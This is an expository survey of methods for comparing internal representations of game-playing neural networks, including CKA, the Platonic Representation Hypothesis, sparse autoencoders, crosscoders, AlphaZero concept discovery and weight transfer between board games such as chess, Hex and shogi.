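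Reinterpretation works perfectly when two games have the same structure under different descriptions. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This game is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a 3×3 magic square whose rows, columns and diagonals are exactly the winning sets. Every position in one game corresponds to a position in the other. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) defines such a translation, or homomorphism, in general terms as a map from the states, actions and observations of one system to those of another, so that each action has matching consequences. Chess and Go have no exact one-to-one translation between them.

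Positions from unlike games have to be matched by concept labels. In chess and Hex, a researcher can label each position by whether the side to move can win at once, whether the opponent is threatening to do so, and whether the game is in its first or second half. These three labels divide each game's positions into eight groups. The researcher averages the activations within each group and compares the two resulting tables of eight rows. This assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both games and that everything else averages out. Having so few rows also sharply raises the CKA expected by chance. If each table has an effective dimension of 4, random pairing gives an average CKA of 4/7, or about 0.57.

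Labels can also overlap. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, checked for this when they tested whether networks give similar activations to maze states that are equivalent by symmetry, or to states that share a best action. Among the equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent. Similar activations for equivalent states could produce some apparent similarity between states with the same best action, but hardly the reverse. In chess and Hex, positions with an immediate win tend to come late in the game, so a match on "can win at once" may be a match on how full or empty the board is.

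Comparing each network with its own game avoids the need for pairing. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) uses CKA to compare a model's activations with a table of similarities computed from the true layout of its environment. The paper describes the measure as imperfect, and its main analyses use the table setting that gave the highest score. High scores for a chess network and a Hex network would show that each reflects the structure of its own game, but not that the two represent any concept in the same way.

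### What the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts

The best-known reason to expect separately trained networks to develop similar representations is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was, the more nearest neighbours its representations of the captions shared with vision models' representations of the images.

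Cifuentes summarises three reasons to expect separately trained networks to converge on similar representations. Training tends to find simple solutions, and there may be few of them. Larger networks can represent more functions, so different architectures are more likely to have a good solution in common. Finally, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a single task.

The hypothesis mainly makes predictions within a game, however, because chess and Go are not two views of the same reality. Strong chess networks should come to resemble each other, even if their architectures differ. Extending the hypothesis across games requires assuming that chess and Go share some structure, such as an opponent who wants the opposite result, and that networks do better by representing it in a general form. The argument from many tasks supports this for one network that plays many games, but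 it is no reason to expect a network that only plays chess to resemble one that only plays Go. If the extended hypothesis is right, the representations of matched chess and Hex positions should become more similar as both networks get stronger.

Cifuentes also proves conditions under which models of similar environments must have similar structure. A model here is a system with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. If its states form a vector space and change by linear maps, the smallest models of two sufficiently similar environments must nearly match, with a mismatch at most proportional to the difference between the environments. Without such restrictions, two models can behave the same way without closely matching in structure. The positive result might apply to a game and a slight variant of it, but it doesn't support a match between models of chess and Go.

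Networks can organise positions differently even within one game. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks, whose architectures differed only in their output layers, to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns how much reward each action will bring, and the other used PPO, which mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The DQN network gave similar activations to states that are equivalent by symmetry, while the PPO network gave similar activations to states with the same best action. A third network, which learned values as DQN does but collected its data as PPO does, resembled the DQN network, so the difference seems to come from what the networks learned to predict. A chess network that only imitates moves and a Hex network that only predicts results might differ for the same reason, even if the games have much in common.

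### World models that learn the same environment

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis on world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. In each model, an image network with fixed weights turned each frame into a list of features, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to forecast the next frame's features. The researchers kept the predictor's design the same but varied the image network, using DINOv2 in four sizes, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text), MAE (which learned to fill in missing parts of images) and ResNet (an older convolutional network).

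Of the five simulated environments, PointMaze and Wall involve navigation, PushT involves pushing an object, and the other two involve moving rope and granular material. Li, Ma and colleagues used mKNN to compare each predictor with the one trained with the smallest DINOv2, which they chose as the reference because it planned well in every environment. Its success rate was 1.00 in PointMaze and 0.90 in both Wall and PushT.

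Predictors with the larger DINOv2 networks resembled the reference most from early in training. Those with SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it over ten rounds of training in most environments, while the one with ResNet stayed the least similar. The image networks already resembled one another to some extent, but this does not fully explain the similarity between predictors. Similarity was usually lower in the predictors after one round of training than in the image features, then often rose again by the tenth. Longer training, up to 50 rounds, did not consistently increase similarity.

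More capable models were also not always more similar to the reference. In PointMaze, the ResNet model was the least similar, although its success rate of 0.76 was slightly above the 0.72 to 0.74 of the three larger DINOv2 models, which were the most similar. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that capable models converge, and it suggests that similarity depends more on the type of image network than on ability.

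The researchers then stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. The success rates were:

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

Li, Ma and colleagues divide each result by the product of the two original models' success rates, which makes the stitched models look better. For DINOv2 and SigLIP in Wall, a success rate of 0.62 becomes 0.80, although 0.62 is only 72% of SigLIP's own rate. Still, most combinations worked, and the two failures show that the adapters could not solve the task by themselves. The researchers attribute the failures to MAE's weaker planning in Wall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the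 MAE model alone succeeded in at least 56% of attempts. Its early layers may hold the necessary information in a form that a small adapter cannot convert.

This is evidence that predictors with the same design can learn compatible representations of the same environment. The evidence doesn't extend to different environments, because every comparison used the same recorded trajectories for both models. Comparing a maze predictor with a rope predictor would raise the same pairing problem as comparing a chess network with a Go network. The study also reports no mKNN scores for untrained predictors or shuffled pairs, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity came from learning.

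### Scores recalibrated against chance

Most of the debate about the hypothesis concerns image and language models, but the objections apply equally to games. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models look more similar partly because they are larger. A wider layer has more activations, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. Researchers also often report only the best-matching pair of layers, so a deeper model has more opportunities for a high score by luck.

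To correct for both effects, they shuffle the pairing many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. They take a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a small model with s = 0.30 and τ = 0.20 scores 0.125, while a larger model with s = 0.40 and τ = 0.35 scores 0.077. The score therefore decreases with size even though s increases.

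Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for mKNN it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues had already found only a very weak trend with CKA.

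Koepke and colleagues question the evidence from neighbours as well. With 1,024 images and captions, a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. The figure fell to 0.8% when the search covered 15 million items. In a small collection, two models can agree on a neighbour because nothing closer is available. Agreement held steady only when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, so the models share broad categories but not fine detail. Among 1,000 chess positions from different games, the nearest neighbours might likewise have little in common beyond the number of pieces left, and agreement about them would not be evidence that two networks represent threats in the same way.

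Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement falls when each image can have several valid captions. Matching positions by label makes this problem extreme, because thousands of chess positions correspond equally well to thousands of Hex positions.

Shi and colleagues defend the original hypothesis on some points. They attribute at least part of the drop on large collections to the measure itself, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a collection grows. They also show that taking the maximum over layers before calibrating can remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this procedure changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers fixed in advance, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. The LLaMA-1 correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only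 three model sizes, but the question of overall convergence remains open.

You et al. argue that convergence is not just local. For each model, they connected all the inputs using links with the shortest total length (a minimum spanning tree), and found that more capable models share more of these links. Shi et al. replied that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly captures the same local similarity as the old one.

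How the activations are processed can matter as much as the choice of measure. In one of Shi and colleagues' comparisons, normalising the activations differently changed the CKA trend for the BLOOMZ models from 0.70 to −1.00. A researcher who tries several processing methods on chess and Go networks could easily find one that shows convergence, so the method needs to be chosen before anyone sees the scores.

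### Untrained networks that resemble each other

Testing whether training produced the similarity requires a comparison with untrained networks, because shuffling the pairs does not reveal this. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and repeated the comparison with randomly initialised versions. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. The overlap between neighbours was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their common architecture and that training makes them less similar.

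Two untrained networks can have highly similar representations because a layer with random weights still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so both networks preserve resemblances that were already in the data. If a chess network and a Hex network scored 0.86 on matched positions before training and 0.61 afterward, the 0.61 would be weaker evidence of shared concepts than it might seem on its own.

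There are good objections to the stronger claim that training makes networks less alike. Usama and Chang do not say which layers the figure of 0.612 covers, and their other averages for trained models vary widely. CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers, 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. Trained models therefore score above or below 0.864 depending on which layers are compared.

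The result doesn't hold for all networks either. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (2020) describes two small networks that learned the same sine curve. From the fourth layer onwards, their CKA was fairly low before training and high afterwards. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022), three transformers learned the same control tasks from recorded data. One had been pre-trained on text, one on images, and one had started from random weights. Their CKA with one another was still small after they had learned the tasks. The untrained score has to be measured for each architecture and set of inputs, because neither its size nor the effect of training is predictable.

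Similarity can also fall when two networks learn a shared concept. Suppose two untrained networks have similar activations mainly because both reflect the number of pieces on the board. Training could add the same representation of threats to both, along with many larger features that only one of them has. CKA would then fall, as it did in the toy example when network B's second activation grew, even though the networks now shared a new concept. An overall CKA score, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether two networks share a concept.

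The score to expect from untrained networks depends on how the games are paired. In Hex and Misère Hex, both networks receive exactly the same boards, so the score could be high before any training, and the relevant measure is how it changes as the networks learn. When chess and Hex positions are matched by labels, the inputs look nothing alike, so a high score between untrained networks would mean that the labels correlate with something visible in both games, such as how much of the board is occupied. If the trained networks then scored no higher, the score would reflect a property of the labels rather than a concept that the networks had learned.

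## Searching for shared features without naming them first

Probes and labelled comparisons can find only the concepts researchers have thought to define. In Othello-GPT, linear probes seemed to fail until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". In a less familiar game, researchers might not think of the right terms, and if an agent outplays every human, there may be no human terms for the concepts it uses.

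*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets. Probing explores only the overlap. A pattern common to a chess network and a Hex network could easily lie outside it, because few people have had reason to describe positions in terms that fit both games. With unsupervised methods, researchers instead look for recurring patterns in the activations first, then try to work out what each one means.

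### A dictionary learned from activations

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version as

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

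ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here h is the list of activations for one position, and f lists how strongly each feature is present. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most features can be switched off. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W_e, W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to reduce the average of

‖h − ĥ‖ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the feature strengths, and neither uses labels. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. With 512 activations and 4,096 features, there are many ways to rebuild h, and the penalty favours those that use few features.

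As a side effect, the penalty makes every strength smaller than accurate reconstruction requires. Karvonen and colleagues therefore replaced the sum of the strengths with the sum of fᵖ, where f is a feature's strength, and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, a feature of strength 32 adds only twice as much to the penalty as a feature of strength 1, so the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active.

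### Scoring features against the board

A learned dictionary is hard to evaluate when nobody knows what it should contain. Board games help because the true position is always available. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each of two networks with the same design, Othello-GPT and a network trained to continue the written moves of 16 million human chess games. They checked the features against 768 facts about a chess board, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 facts about an Othello board.

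Their coverage score looks for the best single feature for each fact. Suppose a feature fires on 40 positions, and the knight really is on f3 in 38 of them. Its precision is 0.95. If the knight is on f3 in 100 positions altogether, the feature's recall is only 0.38. The F1 score combines the two as

2 × 0.95 × 0.38 / (0.95 + 0.38) = 0.54

Coverage is the average of the best F1 scores over all the facts.

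The second score, board reconstruction, lets features work together. The researchers collected every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact, using 1,000 games, and predicted that fact whenever any of its features fired in another 1,000 games. In the example, other features might catch the remaining 62 knights, which would give a high reconstruction score despite the low coverage. This is what happened in both games:

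| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for untrained networks show that the features reflect something the networks learned. But a fact that a probe detects along one direction is often spread over several features, each covering some of the cases. Researchers trying to match features between chess and Hex therefore can't assume that either game's network has a single feature for a concept.

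Some chess features corresponded to ideas more general than a piece on a square. One fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood, and another responded to moves that answer a check by creating a pin. These would be better candidates for comparison across games than one for a knight on f3. Karvonen and colleagues used separate dictionaries for each network and did not compare features across games.

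An earlier attempt on Othello went much worse. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which a sparse autoencoder found only 9 of 180 board features that linear probes could detect. All nine showed whether a square was empty, and none tracked the colour of a disc. The count rose to 33 after the experimenter examined earlier layers and gave the encoder and decoder separate weights. The network was also weaker than the original Othello-GPT, with about 5% illegal moves, and the dictionary had only 1,024 features. The scoring was strict, requiring a single feature to classify each square. It excluded, for example, an easily understood feature that fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. The small dictionary and strict scoring therefore explain part of the low count, but the method also has a real weakness, and the later coverage of 0.52 shows that this weakness remains.

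A dictionary of features can be useful even if nobody interprets them. Cao and colleagues measured how far Othello-GPT's activations moved from one move to the next, and compared the four moves starting with a suspect move to the four before it. Without any labels, this measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when they used feature strengths from the best of eight types of sparse autoencoder, though choosing the best after seeing the scores slightly inflates this figure. The same measurement could be made in any game with a network that reads sequences of moves.

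### Changing play through features

Finding a feature does not show that the network uses it. Maia-2, the chess network that imitates players of different ratings, often fails to respond to threats at low ratings, even though probes by Jiao and colleagues indicate that it encodes them. To test whether the network uses its features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, picked out the features related to each chess concept and amplified them.

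At ratings below 1200, the network's share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%, so the effect depends on which features are amplified, not just on disturbing the network. The share of cases in which the network did not use the relevant concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, while probe accuracy barely changed.

The gain is about two fifths of the gain from retraining the final layer, which reached 82.8%. The features may capture only part of the network's information about a threat. The experiment also reintroduced human-named concepts, because the researchers chose the features by their relation to concepts already on their list.

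### Concepts from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players do not already have. Their method, which used no dictionary, compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explains the choice.

For each concept they looked for a list of weights v with the smallest possible ‖v‖₁ such that

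v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻

at each step, where h⁺ holds the activations along the chosen line and h⁻ those along a rejected one. (In practice the left side has to exceed the right by some margin, or a list of zeros would satisfy the condition.) If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The researchers used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

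They first checked the method on labelled concepts. On unseen positions, the condition held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's evaluation functions. Ten examples were often enough for pieces. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also made it better at puzzles on that theme.

Most of the vectors from the search described a single position or something already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time, trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and tested it on other such positions. They compared its progress with what it achieved when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6%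 of the concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's own games and as many from human games, and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human ones did, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. The filter shows that a vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not whether people lack the idea, so the researchers turned to human players to find out.

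Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first solved puzzles built from three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one concept, AlphaZero places a bishop where it provokes a pawn advance, which creates a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

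All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. The two sets of puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, and some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played another.

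The method requires only a network and its search, so researchers could also run it on AlphaZero's Go and shogi networks, but each vector would still be specific to one network. Teachability offers a way around this, though nobody seems to have tried it. If a student network plays both chess and Hex, teaching it a concept from chess positions should improve its play in Hex positions that call for the same concept, and by more than training on random chess positions would.

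### One dictionary for two networks

Two separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, so feature 17 in one has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that this prevents direct comparison even between training stages of a single network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for several networks at once.

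Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, give the equations. For two networks A and B that process the same input, the crosscoder adds up evidence from both and computes one list of feature strengths:

z = σ(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b)

The function σ keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Each network then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that network's activations from the common list:

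ĥ_A = D_A z and ĥ_B = D_B z

Training reduces the sum of the two squared errors. Every feature therefore has one strength per input but two directions, a in network A and b in network B. Yu and colleagues measure how much the feature belongs to A by its share of the decoder norm,

(‖a‖₁/√n_A) / (‖a‖₁/√n_A + ‖b‖₁/√n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of activations in each network. A share near 1 marks a feature exclusive to A, a share near 0 one exclusive to B, and a share near one half a shared feature.

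Take two toy networks with two activations each and a crosscoder with three features:

| Feature | Encoder weights for A | Encoder weights for B | Constant | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

On one input, network A computes (2, 2) and network B computes (0, 2). Feature 1 receives 1 from each network, so its strength is 2. Feature 2 receives 1 from A, so its strength is 1. Feature 3 comes to −1, which σ sets to 0. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (2, 2) for A and 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2) for B, so both are exact. Feature 1 has a share of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so it is shared. Feature 2 has a share of 2/(2 + 0) = 1, so it is exclusive to A. Feature 3 has a share of 0, so it is exclusive to B.

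The crosscoder identifies feature 1 as shared even though its directions in the two networks are at right angles. The networks don't need to use the same coordinates, so the researcher doesn't have to fit a rotation between them. However, a feature's share depends on the scale of the activations. If all of network A's activations were ten times as large, feature 1's direction in A would be ten times as long, and its share would rise to 0.91. Activations from networks for different games therefore need rescaling before the shares are interpreted.

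The joint encoding also doesn't show which network made a feature fire. In the example, if B computes (0, 0) and A is unchanged, feature 1 still fires with a strength of 1. So a share near one half shows that a feature helps to rebuild both networks' activations, but not that both networks use it on any given input.

### Two games and one dictionary

A crosscoder for a chess network and a Hex network would again need paired positions, because each z is computed from two lists of activations that belong together. How a researcher forms the pairs could largely determine the result. With random pairs, a chess pattern and a Hex pattern would rarely fire together, and the crosscoder would store them as exclusive features. If the researcher instead matched positions by whether the side to move can win at once, any pattern for mate in one and any pattern for a winning stone would always fire together.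 Storing them as one feature would then lower the training loss, and the crosscoder would report a shared feature even if the two networks computed it in unrelated ways. A shared feature would therefore count as a discovery only if it represented something other than the matching labels and whatever correlates with them.

Networks that can process the same positions are natural pairs to compare, such as networks for Hex and Misère Hex, or a chess network before and after further training on Chess960. For comparisons before and after training, Yu and colleagues propose a "swap readout", which places the activations of one version in both versions' slots, so that any change in the features must come from that version. They used it on small language models that had learned to imitate stronger ones. Training had added no features, and more than 98% of the frequently used features fired within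 20% of their earlier rate. The same analysis could show whether learning Chess960 gives a chess network new features or only changes how often it uses the old ones. It would not work for separate chess and Hex networks, because it relies on the two versions having almost the same activations.

A researcher studying one network that plays several games doesn't need pairs. They can collect activations from all the games, train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the mixture and see which features fire in more than one game. Possible subjects include Gato, which Luo and colleagues describe as handling Atari games, robotics and language. They also suggest that, through shared weights, skill with an interface transfers more widely than knowledge of a particular game world, so features that fire in many games may represent only a button press or the edge of the screen.

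As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a crosscoder, or any other shared dictionary, to two unlike games. The closest study covers two rule sets in one small game. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the Game of Hidden Rules, where an agent clears a board of nine objects by putting each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule decides which bucket accepts which shape. For example, the first rule assigns triangles to bucket 3 and squares to bucket 2, while the second assigns triangles to bucket 2 and squares to bucket 0. No shape has the same bucket under both rules. The agent is not told which rule is in force, but one rejected move is enough to identify it.

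The trained agent usually tried one rule and switched to the other after a rejection. Tan and colleagues then fitted one sparse autoencoder to activations from both rule sets, with an extra loss term that rewarded features for predicting the agent's move. Features for "triangle" were active both when the agent wrongly put a triangle in bucket 2 and when it correctly put one in bucket 3. Under the second rule, the "triangle" and "bucket 2" features fired together on a correct first move. The network seems to reuse the same features under both rules but combine them differently. Other features were tied to one rule, such as one that fired when the agent successfully moved a square into bucket 2.

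The researchers took every feature with a precision of at least 0.8 for a concept and measured how often at least one of them fired when the concept was present. This happened 78.5% of the time for the chosen shape and 100% of the time for the chosen bucket. But when any of the features for a bucket fired, the concept was present only 51.3% of the time, because each feature added its own false positives. One feature in the study has the number 8,720, so the dictionary is many times larger than the 256 activations it describes, and some features could look selective by chance. The study gives no scores for an untrained network, which would show how many. The shapes are also visible in the input, and the additional loss term pushed the dictionary towards representing buckets, so these features are weaker evidence of an abstract concept than a shared feature for something the agent had to infer.

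### How a dictionary can mislead

The choice of sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one network. A typical crosscoder penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the lengths of its directions. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 0.04 in network B, and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Deleting that direction adds (2 × 0.04)² = 0.0064 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.1 × 2 × 0.04 = 0.008. Training will therefore delete the direction, and the feature will appear exclusive to network A although B uses it too. Yu and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of features per input, averaged over a batch. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also report, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that exclusive features tend to fire often and for several unrelated reasons. A long list of "chess-only"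 features might therefore contain few concepts that belong only to chess.

A very large signal in the activations can distort a dictionary in another way. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a few activations take enormous values. In the middle layers of these models, between 70% and 99.9% of all variation lies along a single direction. A dictionary can rebuild that direction in many ways. It can use the feature (1, 0) alone, or add (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), whose second parts cancel. The combination varies between training runs, but these arbitrary features look extremely important because removing one breaks the cancellation. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not reappear after retraining the dictionary from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

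The same signal inflates the usual measure of quality. For one model, the dictionary accounted for 99.96% of the variation overall but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan mainly fix this by removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on feature strengths also helped, raising the share for GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%. In a crosscoder, though, such penalties can make shared features look exclusive, so removing the direction is safer for comparing games. Researchers can easily check whether game-playing networks have such a direction. In a network that plays two games, it might be the direction that distinguishes them.

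Even with this repair, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred from one run to the next. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random starts among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never fire and features that duplicate each other. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found features in Othello-GPT that seemed to detect stable discs, which the opponent can never flip, but the features varied between two random starts. They concede that these features may respond to arrangements of edge and corner discs instead of stability.

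This instability limits what a comparison between games can show. If two dictionaries trained on the same chess network match on only half of their features, a 30% match between chess and Hex dictionaries may be close to the most anyone could expect. The comparison needs an upper reference figure from repeated runs on one game and a lower one from untrained networks.

The pressure to use few active features can also split a concept that the network treats as one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for female names and words that stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate feature for that name. A chess feature for threats could similarly fail to fire when a more specific feature, such as "knight threatens queen", fires instead. Dictionaries also merge ideas that occur together,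 such as "red" and "triangle", into one "red triangle" feature, because training favors one active feature over two.

In a network that plays chess and Hex, the same preference for fewer active features would favour "threat in chess" and "threat in Hex" over a general "threat" feature combined with one for the game. A dictionary could then contain no shared threat feature even though the network had a single direction for threats. To address this, Bussmann and colleagues train nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them. The early features therefore have to be general, and the later ones can specialise without replacing them. Reconstruction is slightly less accurate, but a general "threat" feature would have its best chance of appearing, since a small dictionary has no room for a separate threat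 feature for each game.

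## What transfer of trained weights and joint training show

A researcher can test whether a network's weights are useful in another game without examining its activations. They train a network on one game, copy its weights into a network for a second game, and compare that network with one that started from random weights. If the network with copied weights plays better with the same amount of practice at the second game, something in those weights must be reusable. Joint training, in which one network learns several games, allows a similar inference. If that network plays each game better than a network that learned only that game, practice at one game has helped with another.

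These experiments can show that transfer or joint training helps without showing why. The benefit could come from a shared concept such as "threat", from a filter that detects neighbouring pieces, or just from weights that happen to be a good starting point for learning.

### Copying a network from one board game to another

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) describe the broadest experiment with board games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained networks on games from Ludii with Polygames, a program that uses self-play and search much as AlphaZero does.

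An ordinary Hex network can't take a shogi position as input, because the two games have different boards, pieces and moves. The researchers handled different board sizes by using fully convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point of the board. For the value output, the network summarises its activations over the whole board, which also works at any size.

They matched the input grids, or channels, for pieces by meaning. For example, they matched the grid for the first player's stones in Hex to the same grid in Go. In games with several types of piece, they matched pieces by name where possible, and otherwise by how similar their descriptions were in Ludii's language. They considered only what a channel records, not its role in the game.

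Let Θ(k, i) be the first-layer filter that connects input channel i to the k-th activation at each point. If channel i in the old game matches channel j in the new one, the researchers set

Θ_new(k, j) = Θ_old(k, i) for every k.

The researchers gave channels without a match random weights, or zeros if they would not train the network further. They copied the middle layers unchanged and matched the output channels in a similar way. In Hex, one output channel covers all ordinary moves, since a move is just a destination. In shogi, a move also has a starting square, and 49 channels distinguish moves by direction and distance. The Hex channel can be copied to all 49, but almost nothing about moves carries over from shogi to Hex.

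Each network trained for 20 hours on its first game. The researchers then tested the copied network on the new game, both without further training ("zero-shot") and after 20 hours of training on that game. Its opponent had trained on the new game for 20 hours, and both players used search.

### Playing a new game without practice

Without further training, most copied networks lost nearly every game. In transfers among six games in which players try to complete a line, the copied network won less than 5% of its games in 27 of the 30 pairings. The other three pairings were transfers to Connect6, where a player needs six in a row. The network trained on Gomoku, which requires five in a row, won 37% of its Connect6 games.

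The most striking success was transfer from Minishogi, played on a 5×5 board, to full shogi on a 9×9 board, where the copied network won 97% of its games. But a network from Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece and does not let players return captured pieces to the board, also won 53% at shogi. Training on Hasami Shogi is unlikely to be as useful for shogi as training on shogi itself, so the opponent was probably still weak after its 20 hours of shogi training. That makes the 97% less impressive, though the gap between the two win rates suggests that the Minishogi network had learned something more useful.

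Unequal practice also affects the results for different board sizes. In Hex, a network trained on a 9×9 board won every game on a 13×13 board against a network trained there. A network trained on the 13×13 board won less than 1% of games on the 9×9 board. Soemers and colleagues point out that a network trains more in 20 hours on a small board, where games are shorter and computation is faster. The small-board network may have won because it was better trained, not because knowledge transfers more easily to larger boards.

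The published version of the study covers 150 pairs of variants, each tested in both directions. In a summary of the study, *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) suggest that any win rate substantially above 0% could count as some success. This is reasonable because the opponent is a specialist, and a copied network could lose every match against it and still play much better than chance.

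### Gains and losses after further practice

After 20 hours of practice at the new game, the line-completion networks did much better. They won more than half their games in 23 of the 30 pairings, although only seven of these win rates exceeded 60%. The network first trained on Gomoku won 95% of its games at Connect6. Both players had practised the new game for the same time, so the earlier training probably helped. But the copied network had 40 hours of training in total, and the study doesn't show whether 20 extra hours of Connect6 would have helped as much.

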